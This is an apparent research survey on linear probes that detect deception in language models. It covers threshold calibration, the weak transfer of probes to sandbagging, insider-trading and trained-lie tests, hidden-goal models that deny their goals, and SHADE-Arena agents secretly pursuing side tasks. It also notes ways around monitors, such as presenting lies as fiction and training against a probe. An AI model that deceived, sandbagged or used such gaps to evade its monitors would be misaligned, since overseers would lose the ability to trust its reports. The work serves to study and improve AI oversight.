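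Different names can also refer to nearly the same direction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for many kinds of deception in Gemma 2 9B. Within one group, which included "forgery", "exaggeration" and "white lie", the probes' scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Control probes formed a separate group, so the deception probes shared something that the controls lacked. But calling one of them a forgery probe would overstate how specific it is.

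A probe can seem to find a direction for correctness even when its training labels don't mark which answers are correct. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes only on which of several wrong answers a model assigned higher probability. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, these probes still picked out correct answers better than the model's average log-probability did. The paper argues that such directions follow the model's own preferences among answers, which often happen to match the concept the probe is named after.

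The best test of a probe is to change the concept it is named for while keeping the behavior the same. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe meant to predict, just before an AI agent starts to write, whether the agent will give in and leak a secret. The researchers fitted it on model calls labeled as leaking or not leaking. Those labels alone can't show whether the probe tracks giving in or any coming disclosure, but cases where the agent has permission to share the secret could. A similar test of a sleeper agent could ask it to write insecure code for a security lesson, where the user wants such code. If the defection probe also gave those requests high scores, it would be tracking insecure code rather than the model's departure from the user's request.

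## A deception probe with its alarm threshold set on ordinary conversations

Most of the experiments so far measured only how well a detector ranks inputs. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, also set an alarm threshold. They trained a probe on labeled examples of honesty and deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies in ordinary conversations unrelated to deception.

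The out-of-range flag on the quirky models used trusted inputs both to build its probes and to set their normal range. This detector instead trains its probe on labeled examples of dishonesty and uses ordinary conversations only to set the alarm threshold. The labels establish that high readings indicate deception, so an unusually low reading raises no alarm. However, the probe may miss deception unlike its training examples, even if the activations are unusual in some other way.

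### Two training sets

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes the first training set as a contrast between two prompts. One begins "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive person". The experimenters insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to both prompts and record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five. The probe is therefore trained on "The blue whale is the..." without the word that would make the statement true or false. It learns to predict which instruction the model received, whether or not the statement is true.

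The second set consists of role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The labels are harder to assign because they depend on what the model replied. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used a version with 371 replies. GPT-4o labeled 172 of them deceptive, 59 honest and 140 ambiguous, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones.

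Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried probes on sparse autoencoder features and a difference in means. Logistic regression worked best, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Setting the threshold

The probe gives a reading *s* at each token, and the score of a reply with *n* tokens is the average:

*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

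Averaging the probe's token scores smooths out noise at single tokens, but it can hide a short lie in a long reply. If five tokens score +4 and the other 95 score −1, the average is −0.75.

With 1,000 calibration replies, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the replies from ordinary conversations. The experimenters used Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and responses.
2. Average the probe's readings over each reply.
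3. Sort the averages and put the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest, which is the 99th percentile.
4. Flag any new reply whose average is above the threshold.

Ten of the 1,000 ordinary replies score above this threshold, so about 1% of similar replies will cause false alarms. If the replies are independent, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

Cooney and colleagues found that the released code took the 99th percentile over the individual tokens of all the replies pooled together, instead of over the averages. They could reproduce the reported performance only by doing the same. Using the averages, as described above, lowered the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

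The corrected threshold caught fewer replies, so it must be higher, and the original must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. Short replies could explain this, even though averages usually vary less than single tokens. Suppose 980 replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and the other 20 have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The short replies contain only 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is below 1 and all 20 short replies set off the alarm. The 99th percentile of the reply averages is 3.

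### Results by setting

In one test, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In a second, it has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. In a third, on sandbagging, the model receives instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others. The role-play scenarios also test the probe trained on instructions.

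On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction-trained probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as sandbagging and insider trading. It reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary conversations, but the correction to the role-play results suggests this figure may be too high on other tests too.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies and that averaging over tokens caused some errors. They noted that the threshold was unstable, so a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly alter the share of deception caught.

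Similar probes on smaller models did much worse on some of the same tests. The table gives AUROCs from Yoo and Skapars for a probe trained on role-play, and from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* for a probe trained on instructions. The last four rows come from two newer collections. MASK pressures models to contradict their beliefs, and Liars' Bench covers several kinds of lie.

| Test | Role-play probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction probe, Gemma 2 9B |
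|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, first report | 0.706 | – |
| Insider trading, later denial | 0.874 | – |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| Liars' Bench, convincing game | – | 0.984 |
| MASK, disinformation | – | 0.842 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | – | 0.565 |
| MASK, known facts | – | 0.374 |

Despite the poor scores, the activations do contain the relevant information. When Yoo and Skapars trained probes directly on each of their three tests, the AUROCs were between 0.869 and 0.950. But the role-play labels alone were not enough to find the direction that transfers. Yoo and Skapars kept the role-play training data and restricted the probe to a few directions of variation in the activations. Using labeled sandbagging examples to help choose about 14 directions raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.832. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what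 they seemed to represent, without any sandbagging data, the AUROC reached only 0.662.

The wording of the instructions also matters. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70.6% of the variation in AUROC to the wording and 2.7% to the layer. The default wording averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best wording for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, averaged 0.797, but the best single wording chosen in advance reached 0.721. A developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can therefore build a better probe, but a general monitor gains little. Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied set of instructions on 31 models, and the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was slightly lower, at 0.81 instead of 0.84.

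### When conversations change in kind

A threshold set on everyday requests keeps false alarms near 1% only while the conversations resemble those requests. Suppose 5% of a service's replies are fiction, and the probe flags 30% of them but only 1% of everything else. The overall false-alarm rate rises to 2.45%, and fiction causes about 60% of the false alarms. Raising the threshold for all replies would reduce these alarms but let more deception through. A separate threshold for fiction would let less through, as long as a deceptive model couldn't escape detection by presenting its lies as fiction.

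The default instruction-trained probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction on Gemma 2 9B. It also flagged an honest answer in a scenario where the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and is asked to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answered truthfully. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

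The false-alarm rate of the leak-predicting probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* can drift considerably. A threshold that flagged about 5% of control episodes caught about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak. With a threshold set on whole training episodes, the probe still raised alarms in 29% of the test episodes where a Qwen agent refused to leak. Ordinary conversations contain few temptations to leak, so a threshold set on them gives little indication of how often a probe will flag an agent that resists temptation.

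The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of honest conversations with 50 replies will contain at least one. A monitor that stops a conversation at the first alarm therefore needs a threshold based on the false alarm rate per conversation.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most falsification when its threshold is strict. Its probe for falsification, such as an agent making up results, had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the trajectories with falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. If the scores of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would give detection rates of about 79% and 71%. A small group of neutral turns with very high scores could explain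 the difference, because it would raise the threshold but barely change the AUROC.

### Deception or talk about deception?

A probe trained on contrasting instructions could be reading whether the prompt mentions deception. Jayabahu gives a formula for how far the two labels can come apart. If the honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

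½ [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₔ]

where *d*ₕ is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and *d*ₔ how often it lies under the deceptive one. If it lies 5% of the time under the first and 60% under the second, the labels agree on 77.5% of examples. Jayabahu also inserted replies that stated no answer at all, so that none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions from the activations over those replies.

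von Klinski and colleagues tested both of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using role-played characters such as the flat-earther. In the first test below, the false answers follow a prompt that assigns the character and the true answers follow an ordinary prompt. In the second, both kinds of answer follow the character's prompt. The third is their square-bracket test, in which only the false answer obeys the instruction. The AUROCs measure how well the probes rank true answers as more honest than false ones.

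| Test | Instruction-trained probe | Role-play-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for true and false answers | 0.862 | 0.941 |
| Same character prompt for both | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| False answer follows the instruction | 0.170 | 0.393 |

The instruction-trained probe scored below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The role-play probe did better, perhaps because its labels depended on the replies, but it also scored below chance when a true answer broke an instruction. The Boeing example fits this pattern because the honest answer went against what the prompt asked for.

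The *AgentDecept* result is also hard to explain as the probe detecting Gemini's intent. Gemini produced the trajectories, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text, so whatever the probe detected had to be recoverable from the text. Such a probe can still help spot deceptive conduct, but it loses the main advantage of looking inside the model that may be lying.

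Some newer probes seem to detect more than the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts, most of which end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" The set includes lies followed by honest admissions and honest answers followed by false confessions. A probe that reacted to any deception earlier in the conversation would get many of these wrong.

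A further test used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two models gave the same denial, but it was false for only one. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the visible text couldn't have revealed which were false. Across eight such models, asking the model whether it had lied and measuring the output probability that it would admit it worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

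Researchers also disagree about whether role-played lies are the right thing to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs fits this definition because they would act differently if the opponent believed something else. A model told to play a liar may just be following the script. To tell these apart, they suggest changing the situation, including what the model believes, and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly. Chughtai also co-wrote the original probe paper, whose main tests rely partly on such fictional scenarios.

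### Lies without an instruction to lie

Probes do much worse when nobody has told the model to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares deceptive and truthful replies to the same scenario. When the prompt included an added instruction to deceive, the detector gave the deceptive reply the higher score in 90% to 100% of pairs. Without that instruction, it did so in 53% to 72%, depending on the model and the detector's training data. Some of these spontaneous lies were subtle. In one case, the supposedly deceptive reply disclosed a security breach in almost the same words as the truthful one, and the two scores differed by less than 0.01. Doubtful labels may therefore explain part of the drop.

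The instruction-trained probe, or Apollo probe, was one of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues found much weaker on trained lies than on prompted ones. They rebuilt it for each model and set its threshold on ordinary chat from Alpaca. Its median AUROC was 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on trained ones, while its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the probe caught only about 5% of the trained lies. The AUROC of 0.75 shows that the probe's scores still partly distinguished trained lies from honest responses, but the threshold set on ordinary chat was in the wrong place to separate them.

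Training may not be the main cause, because the Apollo probe also seems to have trouble with this kind of lie when it comes from a prompt. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an unmodified model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was again near 0.5. A different probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", reached 0.85 on the prompted version.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) includes both prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues note that the Apollo-style probe was near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. More flexible detectors can have the same weakness. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 models to classify their own replies as lies or truths (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026). The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70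 and 0.75 on other kinds.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better transfer. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks where an agent secretly pursues a second goal, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when they used their full training set of about 153,000 transcripts, whereas Hopkins and colleagues used about 5,000 examples per training run. This difference may explain some of the gap, but the tests and detectors also differed. Averages of simple linear probes were within 0.05 of the more complex designs on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they reached 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the best designs.

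The agent results do not solve the calibration problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using the honest steps of the test itself, so the rate on that test was guaranteed to be correct. On BashArena, another test with longer episodes, a general follow-up question caused false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

The probes also missed an inactive goal. One model had learned to steer paying customers toward a fictional cloud company and to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to paying customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The model may not have represented the goal in its conversations with free users.

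Political censorship is an example of how false statements can arise in normal model development. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on models developed in China, using sensitive political questions, and found AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also finds that probes are effective on such models and need little compute, although simply asking the censored model to classify its own reply was a strong alternative.

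### Probes in deployed systems

The reported uses of probes in deployed systems are for detecting misuse by users rather than deception by the model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as the first stage of their jailbreak defenses. A probe takes little enough compute to check every exchange. Its threshold can be fairly low because a slower classifier can then examine the exchanges it flags.

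Misuse is also easier to calibrate for, because people can usually tell from the text whether a request is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests cyberattack probes on a deliberately different kind of harmless prompt. The harmless prompts likely to cause false alarms were unrelated to coding in the validation data, but were all about coding in the test data. Tests of deception probes rarely check the threshold this way. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less reliable, so false-alarm and detection rates measured before such training may no longer hold.
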